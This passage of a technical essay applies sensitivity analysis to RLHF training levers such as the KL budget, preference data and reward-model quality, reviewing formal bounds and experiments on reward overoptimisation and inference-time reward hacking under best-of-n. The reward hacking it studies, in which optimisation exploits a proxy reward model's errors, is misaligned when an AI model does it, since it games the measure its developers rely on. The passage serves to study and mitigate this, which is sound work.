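Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave the objection a geometric form. Picture the possible settings of three inputs as a cube with sides of length one, and start at its centre. Moving one input by ½ in either direction leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner. All six of these points lie on the sphere that just fits inside the cube, and the sphere fills about half of the volume. In d dimensions the fraction is

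π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1))

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. It comes to 0.52 for three inputs and 0.0025 for ten. One-at-a-time tests with ten inputs therefore leave more than 99.75% of the space unexplored, and even this is generous, because the tests stay on a cross inside the sphere.

The small volume that one-at-a-time tests cover is a problem when the inputs interact. If the inputs' effects simply add, an analyst can work out the result at any corner from the tests along the cross, even with a thousand inputs. In the three-fault system from the previous section, an analyst who starts from a system without faults and introduces each fault alone finds losses of 0, 1 and 1. Adding these gives a predicted loss of 2 at the corner where all three faults are present, but the actual loss there is 12.

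In 2019, Saltelli and a larger group published *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, a review of how other researchers do sensitivity analysis. They searched a database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and found about 6,000. They took the twenty most-cited papers from each of 19 subject areas, read the 324 that remained after removing overlaps, and kept the 280 that contained a relevant analysis.

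Of these papers, 41% used a global method, which moves several inputs together or repeats the test at many points. Another 34% changed one input at a time, and in the remaining 25% the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. Saltelli and colleagues consider a one-at-a-time test adequate only for a linear model, and they could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth of the papers. According to the abstract, 42% of the papers fail to explore the inputs properly. According to the conclusion, up to 65% used inadequate methods, and the figure would still be over 20% if every model of unclear linearity were linear.

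The reviewers suggest several reasons why modellers test one input at a time. The results are easy to interpret because only one thing has changed. Moving many inputs together is more likely to crash the model, and a global analysis can produce an embarrassingly wide range of predictions. In the 2017 preprint of the review, they add that modellers often feel comfortable with their baseline and don't want to move far from it. That reluctance sounds like a weakness in someone forecasting the climate, but it may be sensible for someone adjusting a working system.

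### Sobol indices, Morris screening and averaged derivatives

There are several methods between a single slope and a complete map. The best known are Sobol indices, which use variance. The first-order index of input i is the share of the output's variance that the input explains by itself, and the total index also includes every interaction in which it takes part:

first-order index = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

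total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

In the three-fault system, suppose each fault is present with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The average loss is then 3 and its variance is 13.75. The average loss is 5 with the oversized KL budget and 1 without it. The variance of these two averages is 4, so the optimiser's first-order index is 4/13.75, or 29%. The reward model and the data have 22% each, and the remaining 26% comes from interactions. The total indices, which overlap, are 54% for the optimiser and 37% each for the reward model and the data.

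The total index can be interpreted through local tests. Goda shows that its numerator is half the average squared difference in output between two systems that are identical except that one input has been redrawn at random. In the three-fault system, introducing the oversized KL budget adds 0, 3, 3 or 10 to the loss, depending on which other faults are present. The average of the squares is 29.5. We halve this because a redraw changes the setting only half the time, and halve it again as Goda's formula requires, which gives 7.375, or 54% of the variance.

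Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991, uses the same differences more directly. The analyst picks several starting points at random, changes each input by one step from there, and records the change in output divided by the size of the step. An input with a large average and a small spread has much the same effect everywhere. A large spread means the effect depends on the settings of the other inputs or on where the step starts. The optimiser's four differences average 4 and range from 0 to 10, so an engineer who had measured only one would know very little about the other three. Analysts often average absolute values so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

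Rutjens, Band and colleagues note in *Elementary effects for models with dimensional inputs of arbitrary type and range* that researchers have almost always applied the elementary effects method to inputs without units. Levers measured in nats or comparisons do have units. To compare them, a team has to rescale each one to a range of plausible settings, and a wider range makes a lever look more important.

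Derivative-based global measures average the square of the slope over the whole range of inputs. If every input is uniform between 0 and 1, an input's total Sobol index can't exceed this average divided by the product of π² and the output's variance. A small average is therefore enough to show that an input has little effect on the output's variance.

The methods differ by orders of magnitude in how much computation they need. The numbers below are based on illustrative choices of 10 starting points for Morris screening, 100 for averaged derivatives and 500 for Sobol indices. The Sobol calculation needs two sets of random settings plus, for each lever, another set that combines the two.

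| Method | Runs for d levers | 3 levers | 10 levers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lever at a time, both directions | 2d | 6 | 20 |
| Morris screening | 10(d + 1) | 40 | 110 |
| Averaged squared derivatives | 100(d + 1) | 400 | 1,100 |
| Sobol first-order and total indices | 500(d + 2) | 2,500 | 6,000 |

Each run is a complete training run, so most teams can't use the methods in the last two rows unless their models are very small.

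Random seeds also cause a problem, because these methods usually assume that the same inputs always give the same output. If an analyst applies Goda's identity to noisy training runs, the variance between seeds enters the numerator for every lever, so even a lever with no effect gets a positive total index. The same happens with averages of squares or absolute values. The analyst has to estimate the seed variance from repeated runs and subtract it.

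Old training logs can't easily replace new runs, because engineers tend to change inputs together, for example by training larger reward models on larger data sets. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* that Sobol indices become hard to interpret when inputs depend on one another in this way.

A team that worries about rare disasters may care less about the variance of gold reward than about the chance that the reward falls below some minimum. Monteiro and colleagues describe versions of the indices for this purpose, in which the output is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. With plain random sampling, estimating a failure probability of one in a thousand to within about 10% takes around 100,000 evaluations.

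### What the objection means for an engineer

Saltelli and colleagues want to know how uncertain a prediction is and which inputs cause that uncertainty. Nobody knows the true value of an uncertain input to a climate model, so the analyst must consider the whole range. A team sets its own KL budget, however, so if the budget is 10 nats, the team can choose its next step without knowing what would happen on average between 2 and 20.

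Averaging can hide a local effect, as in Bourrat's anxiety example. In the chatbot example with 500,000 comparisons, the gold reward is 0.20 at budgets of both 2 and 10 nats, so the average slope between them is zero. But the team needs the slope at 10 nats, which is −0.08.

The critics' definitions do not rule out using local sensitivity analysis to choose the next improvement. Saltelli and colleagues required the word "uncertainty" in their search partly to exclude sensitivity analysis for design and optimisation, which they call a separate topic. Herin and colleagues list four aims of global sensitivity analysis: exploring the model, finding inputs that don't matter, ranking those that do, and checking robustness to assumptions about the inputs' distributions. Choosing the next improvement is not among them, although *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper from the field,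 describes new prospects for supporting decisions.

The objection is still partly right, because a team doesn't control everything that affects its slopes. For instance, it may not know how many of its comparisons are mislabelled. If the best next step differs between a 5% and a 15% mislabelling rate, a single measured slope is not enough, and the team has good reason to repeat the measurement under several assumptions about the labels.

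One-at-a-time tests can also miss improvements that require two changes. Suppose the chatbot team has tuned its KL budget to 6 nats. Raising the budget to 12 loses 0.36, so the team would reject that change if it tested it alone. Doubling the data alone gains 0.18, but doing both gains 0.36. The team would find this improvement if it retested the KL budget after adding data, or if it had measured the cross-derivative beforehand.

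Local tests can change several levers at once. Saltelli and colleagues point out that statisticians who design experiments move factors in groups. With three levers, the team can train one system at each of the eight combinations of "up" and "down" around the operating point. Every run contributes to every slope, because four of the eight systems have a given lever up and four have it down. These eight runs estimate each slope, averaged over the small steps in the other levers, as precisely as one-at-a-time tests with four seeds on each side, which take 24 runs. They also yield the three cross-derivatives. For a team that already knows its operating point, this seems a better response to the objection than mapping the whole space. With ten levers the full design has 1,024 combinations, but some designs use only a fraction of them.

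### Importance scores for hyperparameters

Machine-learning researchers face the same choice when they ask which hyperparameters matter. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, so most levers are hyperparameters or something similar.

The standard global tool is functional ANOVA, a version of the analysis of variance that Lewontin criticised. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes the method. Researchers collect the settings and results of many training runs and fit a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict performance from the settings. For each value of a hyperparameter, they average the predicted performance over all values of the others. They then divide the variance of the predictions among single hyperparameters and groups of them. Like Iooss and Prieur's fast approximation, the forest avoids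 the thousands of runs that Sobol indices would otherwise need.

The main local alternative is an ablation study, in which researchers change individual settings between a default configuration and a tuned one and record how performance changes. *Finding One's Bearings in the Hyperparameter Landscape* (2024) notes that this provides no information about regions far from those two configurations. Functional ANOVA is a global method, so regions of poor performance can distort its results. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) found that a few combinations with very high errors accounted for so much of the variance that no hyperparameter appeared important on its own. Keeping only the best configurations made the analysis much more local and gave a better estimate for the region of reasonable performance.

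*From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out that functional ANOVA, a variance-based method, does not show whether to raise or lower a hyperparameter. The sign of a slope gives that direction.

The scores also depend on how each tool defines importance. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) compared three tools on networks trained to play scenarios from the video game Doom. In one scenario, functional ANOVA gave a hyperparameter an importance of 0.33, while a variant that concentrates on the best-performing configurations gave it 0.16. The tools' rankings agreed well in that scenario but poorly in most of the others. The researchers concluded that the hyperparameters responsible for variation over the whole space differ from those responsible for the best results.

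*HyperSHAP* (2025) tested this by using functional ANOVA and two Shapley-based scores to each choose the two most important hyperparameters, then tuning only those two. Both Shapley-based scores led to clearly better performance than functional ANOVA, and the score for tunability (roughly, the improvement available from tuning) did better than the score for sensitivity. This is some evidence that Shapley values can guide action, which the three-fault example might have led us to dismiss. But the task was to choose which hyperparameters to search over a wide range, not to predict the effect of a small change to a system already in use.

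Developers of these tools have not settled on one measure. *ExaTune* (2026), which explores hyperparameter settings exhaustively, reports three: the share of variance that a hyperparameter explains alone, its rank correlation with performance, and the gap between its best and worst average results. It then averages the rankings from the three measures to guard against the faults of any single one. These measures pool results from every combination of the other settings, so none of them measures the marginal effect at the operating point.

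A team using any of these tools to diagnose proxy failure also has to choose the right outcome variable. Training logs usually record the proxy reward. If the team fits a random forest to those logs, a larger KL budget will appear to help throughout the range of overoptimisation.

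## Formal models of preference data and the KL budget

To measure a slope directly, a team has to train its system several times. With a formal model, it can calculate the slope and see where the slope changes abruptly. Aouad and colleagues analyse a model with two levers, the number of preference comparisons and the KL budget. Their main result is an upper limit on the gain in gold reward that depends on only one of the two at a time.

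### Choosing from a list of responses

In one formal model, the possible responses form a long, fixed list. Each response's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The same response can be relevant to many prompts, so p represents how well comparisons collected for some prompts carry over to others.

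The developers collect M comparisons between pairs of responses on the list, choosing the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompts that will come later. A base policy picks relevant responses without using any information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. An informed policy's choices can depend on the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the base policy can't exceed the budget K. Its gain is its average gold reward minus μ.

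For every informed policy, Aouad and colleagues prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where min means the smaller of the two quantities. The bound holds for error-free labels and for labels with Bradley–Terry noise. It also holds however the developers use the comparisons, even if they never fit a reward model.

### Where the two limits come from

The KL half follows from a standard inequality in information theory. For any two probability distributions P and Q and any function f,

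average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log(average of e^f under Q)

Let P describe the informed policy's choices and Q the base policy's. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The base policy ignores rewards, so under Q the reward is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality then reads t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

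gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

For the data half, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. Of the compared responses, at most 2pM are relevant to a typical prompt. The policy can't do better than to pick the best of these every time, or an uncompared response if they are all below average. Let Z be the gain from that ideal choice. The largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum, so

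average of e^(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the left side. This gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and the same choice of t finishes the proof.

### One limit at a time

Suppose σ = 1, p = 0.1 and M = 10,000. Then log(1 + 2pM) is log 2,001, or 7.60 nats, which we call the data limit. Here is the upper bound on the gain for several budgets, before and after the team doubles its data.

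| KL budget | 10,000 comparisons | 20,000 comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 nats | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 6 nats | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| 10 nats | 3.90 | 4.07 |
| 11 nats | 3.90 | 4.07 |

At 5 nats, the KL budget is the binding limit. The slope of the bound is 1/√(2K), or about 0.32 per nat, and more data would not raise the bound. At 10 nats, the amount of data is the binding limit, so a larger budget would not help, but doubling the data would raise the bound from 3.90 to 4.07. To make one more nat usable, the team needs e (about 2.7) times as many comparisons, which is about 17,000 more for the first extra nat and about 47,000 more for the second.

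Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). Best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. But p is unknown for real data sets, and changing it from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the data limit from 7.6 nats to 5.3. A team that can measure gold reward could instead raise its budget slightly and check whether gold reward still increases.

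However, local measurements can miss or distort the change at 7.60 nats. A team at 5 nats would find that the slope for data and the cross-derivative are both zero, and would have no warning that comparisons become valuable once the budget passes 7.60. A team at exactly 7.60 that tested one nat up and one nat down would calculate a slope of 0.13 per nat, although cutting a nat loses 0.27 and adding a nat gains nothing. Real systems presumably have a rounded bend here instead of a sharp corner, but a two-sided test across it would still mislead.

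Blame shares mislead in a different way. Suppose the team has 5 nats and 10,000 comparisons, and its "no fault" reference point is 10 nats and 120,000 comparisons. If the system always achieved the bound, the shortfall would be 1.31. The Shapley value assigns 78% of that to the KL budget and 22% to the data, yet collecting all 110,000 missing comparisons would gain nothing until the team also raised the budget. The marginal effects correctly describe the first step, but the data's 22% share includes the benefit of data after a budget increase that hasn't happened yet.

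All these figures come from an upper bound, and the slopes of a real system may differ. Aouad and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a favourable choice of comparisons and base policy. For large budgets and data sets, it approaches the same formula with a data limit of log(p√(2M)), which is only 2.65 nats in the example. The two bounds therefore don't determine whether another nat helps between 2.65 and 7.60 nats, a range that includes the operating point of 5 nats. For finite budgets, the lower bound also includes a constant that is below 0.1 in the proof, so the guaranteed gain in the example is less than 0.2.

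The gap exists because the two bounds treat comparisons differently. The upper bound allows for 20,000 different responses, as if each comparison could reveal the exact rewards of two new ones. The lower bound uses comparisons to rank 141 responses, which takes nearly 10,000 pairs. About 14 of the 141 are relevant to a typical prompt, and the best of 14 normal draws is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the team instead compared 10,000 separate pairs, it would know only which response won each pair, and the average winner is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. So in this model the choice of pairs matters as well as their number, and a slope "per 1,000 comparisons" is meaningful only for a stated way of choosing them.

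### Testing the data limit

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter policy. The gold model labelled 300 separate pairs of responses per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data sets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

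They evaluated on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They applied best-of-n with n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of n. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses by e^(r/τ) to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. They then fitted four curves of the form a + b × f(M) to the peaks. The table gives the share of variance each curve explains (R²) for some of the settings.

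| Proxy | Labels | Search | √log M | log M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The returns to data clearly diminish, and much faster than they would under square-root growth. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. With noisy labels, about a third of which differ from the exact ones, log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy under both search methods. Even with exact labels, significance tests can't separate the two forms for that proxy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the tests favour √log M.

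The choice between these two curves hardly matters for the next purchase of data, but it matters more for a long extrapolation. If both curves pass through the same values at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a further hundredfold increase in data adds 59% of the gain between those two points under one curve and 74% under the other.

The fits don't test the whole theorem. Each point is a peak over n, so the fits describe the value of data after retuning the search, which can differ from its value at a fixed KL budget. An appendix plots gold and proxy reward against n for four data set sizes, but the researchers didn't fit the formula to those curves. The switch from one binding limit to the other, which matters most for deciding which factor to change, therefore remains untested.

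The amount of training also changed with the amount of data. The larger data sets had more prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Every training update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy got one update with the smallest data set and 500 with the largest. Some of the apparent benefit of data may come from longer training. None of these experiments involved training a policy, because both search methods only select or reweight responses from a fixed pool.

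The data also help in a different way in the experiment than in the theory. In the selection model, developers who compare separate pairs can't gain more than 0.56 standard deviations, however many comparisons they collect, and they gain nothing from responses they never compared. The experiment used separate pairs and tested the proxies on new prompts, so the growth in gold reward must come from features that the proxy learned to recognise across responses. The model represents such learning only crudely, through p. I therefore think the formula describes these results well, but I wouldn't conclude that the selection model explains them.

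Other formal work gives different growth rates because it addresses a different question. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes earlier proofs that, with a KL penalty, the number of samples needed to learn a policy within ε of the best one is proportional to 1/ε. Without the penalty, the usual rate is 1/ε². Getting ten times closer therefore takes about ten times as much data with the penalty, compared with a hundred times as much without it. "Best" here means having the highest reward after subtracting the penalty, so the result describes how fast the team approaches a target that the penalty has already set. It doesn't show how much gold reward the team would gain from a weaker penalty.

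### Why the theory has a plateau and no decline

The selection model can't produce overoptimisation with the proxy that Aouad and colleagues construct for it. Their proxy reward is the posterior mean of a response's gold reward given all the comparisons. If a policy picks responses using only those comparisons and the prompt, its expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, so raising one raises the other. The policy also never has to use all of a larger KL budget. Beyond the data limit, the marginal gain from another nat falls to zero but doesn't become negative.

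A trained reward model has no such guarantee, because strong search can exploit its errors. The upper bound still applies, but gold reward can fall well below it. Gold reward eventually fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. A team that knows it has passed the data limit should therefore not conclude that the extra KL budget is harmless.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) analyses a model that does allow gold reward to decline. Under the paper's assumptions, as search strength increases, gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, from rising to falling or from falling to rising. If it rises and then falls, a team can find the best n by following the local slope. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which the marginal benefit is zero, and it needs examples with gold scores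 to do this. If gold reward falls and then rises, following the slope from a small n moves the team in the wrong direction.

Their theorem as stated covers any bounded, non-negative gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose a response has a gold reward of 1 if its proxy reward is between the 50th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the average gold reward is

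0.6^n − 0.5^n + 0.999^n − 0.998^n

This rises from 0.101 at n = 1 to 0.112 at n = 2, drops to 0.015 at n = 10, climbs to 0.25 at n = 700 and then falls towards zero. A team that followed the slope from n = 1 would stop at n = 2 and miss the higher peak at n = 700. Best-of-n is guaranteed to have a single peak if average gold reward rises and then falls as proxy reward increases. That is plausible for many reward models, but a team has to check it with gold scores across the whole range of proxy reward, including the rare responses at the top.

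### Changing the selection rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask whether a larger n would be less harmful under a selection rule other than best-of-n. They measure the reward model's error as ε², its average squared error on the starting policy's responses. For best-of-n, the shortfall in gold reward relative to a good comparison policy is at most roughly

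C/n + √(n × ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here C measures how rarely the starting policy produces the comparison policy's responses. The first term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one.

For instance, suppose a reward model overrates 1% of responses by 0.5 and scores the rest correctly. Its average squared error is only 0.0025. But a sample of 100 contains at least one overrated response 63% of the time, and √(100 × 0.0025) is 0.5, the full size of the error. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n loses about this much in some cases. Average accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to the marginal effect of n.

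Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each response a weight of

max(0, (r − λ)/β)

where r is its proxy reward, β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the average weight equal to 1. The algorithm goes through the sampled responses and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight. A response can become at most roughly 1/β times as likely as it was under the starting policy (for rewards between 0 and 1), however many responses the algorithm draws. Best-of-n has no such cap.

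With enough samples, the shortfall under this rule is at most roughly

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

The guarantee no longer depends on the number of samples n, so a team can increase n without weakening it. Performance can still decline as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. The team has to tune β instead. Too large a value makes the rule ignore useful differences in proxy reward, and too small a value lets errors through. The best value depends on C and ε, which the team usually doesn't know.

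Huang and colleagues tested both rules with n = 8,192. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the starting policy and the cautious rule was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, the gains were 13.1% for best-of-n and 12.4% for the cautious rule. Many differences on this and two other benchmarks were not statistically significant. The comparison favours the cautious rule, because the researchers tuned its β but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

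Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider the earlier rule too conservative because it treats unusual responses alike whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They keep best-of-n but subtract an uncertainty penalty from each score. To estimate uncertainty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unlike those the reward model can judge reliably. On GSM8K, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it fell from 82.6% to 81.1%.

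The penalty was less effective on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, after the researchers trained the small network only on maths responses. Accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, compared with a fall from 17.3% to 1.7% without the penalty. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the kind of error in models that control robots. Replacing a strict choice of the highest score with a softer, random choice helped modestly, but no single degree of softness was best for both task success and safety under every type of scoring error.

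The slope for n measures the effect of more search under the current selection rule. If a team finds that this slope is negative, it has good reason to stop increasing n, but it may gain more by changing the rule. There is no small step from one rule to another, so the team has to run both to find out whether the change helps.

### Strong preferences and fragile inferences

The selection model counts all comparisons equally, but some labels affect a reward model's judgements far more than others. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study this in the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose the data contain comparisons of response A with C, and of C with B, but none of A with B. The formula still implies a preference between A and B, because the odds multiply:

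odds(A over B) = odds(A over C) × odds(C over B)

Let u be the probability that A beats C, and v the probability that C beats B. The derivative of the inferred probability that A beats B with respect to u is

v(1 − v) / (u + v − 2uv − 1)²

At u = v = 0.5 this derivative equals 1, so a change of one percentage point in u moves the inferred preference by about one point. At u = 0.99 and v = 0.01 it is about 25. Here annotators prefer both A and B to C 99% of the time, so the inferred preference between A and B is even. If u falls from 99% to 98%, the probability that A beats B drops from 50% to 33%. The derivative would predict a drop to 25%, so it is inaccurate even for a one-point change.

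The derivative is large only when the two strong preferences imply a close contest between A and B. If u and v are both 0.99, A is clearly better than B, and the derivative is about 0.01. The large value at 0.99 and 0.01 comes from the difficulty of measuring near-certain preferences. A fall from 99% to 98% changes the score gap by 0.7, about the same as a fall from 67% to 50%. With 100 annotations of a pair at 99%, the standard error is already one percentage point.

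Strong preferences are common in at least some reward models. Xu and Kankanhalli ran a 70-billion-parameter reward model on 8,552 pairs of responses from a public data set. In 1,795 of the pairs, the model assigned a probability of 99% or more to the response that annotators had chosen. A smaller reward model did so in only 167.

The researchers also show how this can lead to a bad judgement. A user had asked for a poison that makes someone ill without killing them. The 70B model gave a 95% probability that a response asking why the user wanted to know was better than a short, harmful answer. The researchers then added a sentence to the first response in which the assistant says it is unsure whether it wants to tell the user. The response's probability of beating a longer harmful answer fell only slightly, from 99.9% to 98.2%, but its probability of beating the short one fell to 44%.

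To test whether trained policies are also sensitive, the researchers used direct preference optimisation to train an 8-billion-parameter model on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In one set of data, dogs beat cats 99% of the time. The researchers varied how often cats beat birds, and never compared dogs with birds. A fairly small change in that rate took the model from almost never preferring dogs over birds to almost always preferring them. When dogs beat cats only half the time, the preference changed more gradually. Some of the swings happened outside the region where the formula predicts high sensitivity, and the researchers tentatively attribute this to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, and people's preferences sometimes aren't.

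These derivatives describe inferred preferences, so they aren't marginal effects on gold reward. The best policy reweights responses by e^(r/τ), so the same labelling error can do much more harm after a team weakens the KL penalty. A slope for label quality measured under the old penalty may underestimate the effect under the new one.

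## Experiments with simulated preferences

Gold reward levels off in the selection model, but it often falls with trained reward models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this decline, and later researchers have largely copied their design. Gao and colleagues also found a formula for gold reward that we can use to calculate marginal effects and check how far they hold when search becomes much stronger.

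### The original experiment

All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project on following instructions. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

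They optimised against each proxy using best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that changes the policy in small steps. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policy kept moving away from its starting point during training.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Because gold reward on a single prompt varies this erratically, a team needs to average over many prompts to measure a slope. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judges, and here it scored the pothole above the sponge.

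### Two laws for gold reward

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the harm that builds up with distance. Their values depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues arrived at both formulas by trying different forms on their data. The second formula can't be right near d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated much worse.

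The researchers connect α and β with different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected gold score of a response is then

proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. This kind of noise lowers α by making optimisation less productive, but gold reward still rises whenever proxy reward does, so the noise can't explain a decline in gold reward. The researchers expect the decline to come mainly from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and they interpret β as mostly a measure of the harm from those responses.

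Larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of reward-model size. Under reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size while β fell as the reward model grew, so a larger reward model helped mainly by making long-distance optimisation less harmful.

### Marginal effects on the curve

Differentiating the best-of-n law gives

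∂R/∂d = α − 2βd

∂R/∂β = −d²

The curve peaks where the first slope is zero, at d = α/2β, and its height there is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, where the marginal effect of the KL budget is zero. Suppose a team has gone past the peak to d = 4, where the gold reward is 0.80. The slope of the gold reward with respect to d is −0.6 there, so a tighter budget would raise the reward. The slope with respect to β is −16, so a better reward model, with a lower β, would also help.

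| Change | d | β | Gold reward | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | |
| tighten the KL budget | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| halve β | 4 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| tighten and halve β | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| halve β, then retune | 5 | 0.1 | 2.50 | 1.70 |

Each slope correctly predicts the effect of the next small step, but a team that acts on both does worse than one that only improves the reward model. Once β is 0.1, the slope for distance at d = 4 is +0.2, so the best move is now loosening rather than tightening. The team could have anticipated this reversal from the cross-derivative, −2d. At d = 4 it is −8, so a fall of only 0.075 in β brings the slope for distance from −0.6 to zero.

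A blame share would be a worse guide to the first step. If the "no fault" setting is d = 2.5 and β = 0.1, the total loss to be shared out is 1.08. The Shapley value assigns about 103% of it to the reward model and −3% to the optimiser, because the longer distance would have improved the result with the better reward model. Yet the team can gain 0.45 immediately by tightening the KL budget, perhaps by going back to an earlier checkpoint.

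Engineers cannot set β directly, but suppose that doubling the reward model's size lowers β by 0.01 and leaves α unchanged. The doubling is then worth 0.16 at d = 4 but only 0.06 at d = 2.5. As in the earlier chatbot example, improving the reward model looks most valuable to a team that is optimising too hard.

These numbers only illustrate the algebra. Best-of-n would need about 24 million samples to reach d = 4, although reinforcement learning can go much further. Under the reinforcement-learning law the peak is at

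d = e^(α/β − 1)

so it can move a long way when β changes. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

### From 1,000 samples to 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curves fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold rewards well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. They also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the early part of each run and extrapolated it to the rest, but they had already seen those runs when they chose the formula.

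Taking sixty times as many samples raised d, the formula's measure of search, by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

A tangent can still fail over that range. With the invented coefficients above, the slope at n = 1,000 is +0.03, so a team that measured it precisely would expect a tiny benefit from more search. By n = 60,000, the gold reward has dropped from 1.25 to 1.16 and the slope is −0.27. The curve captures this decline because β describes how the slope changes with distance, which a single slope can't show.

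A team that trusts the formula can recover the whole curve from measurements at one operating point. If R is the gold reward there, relative to the starting policy, and s is the slope with respect to d, then

β = (R/d − s)/d

α = 2R/d − s

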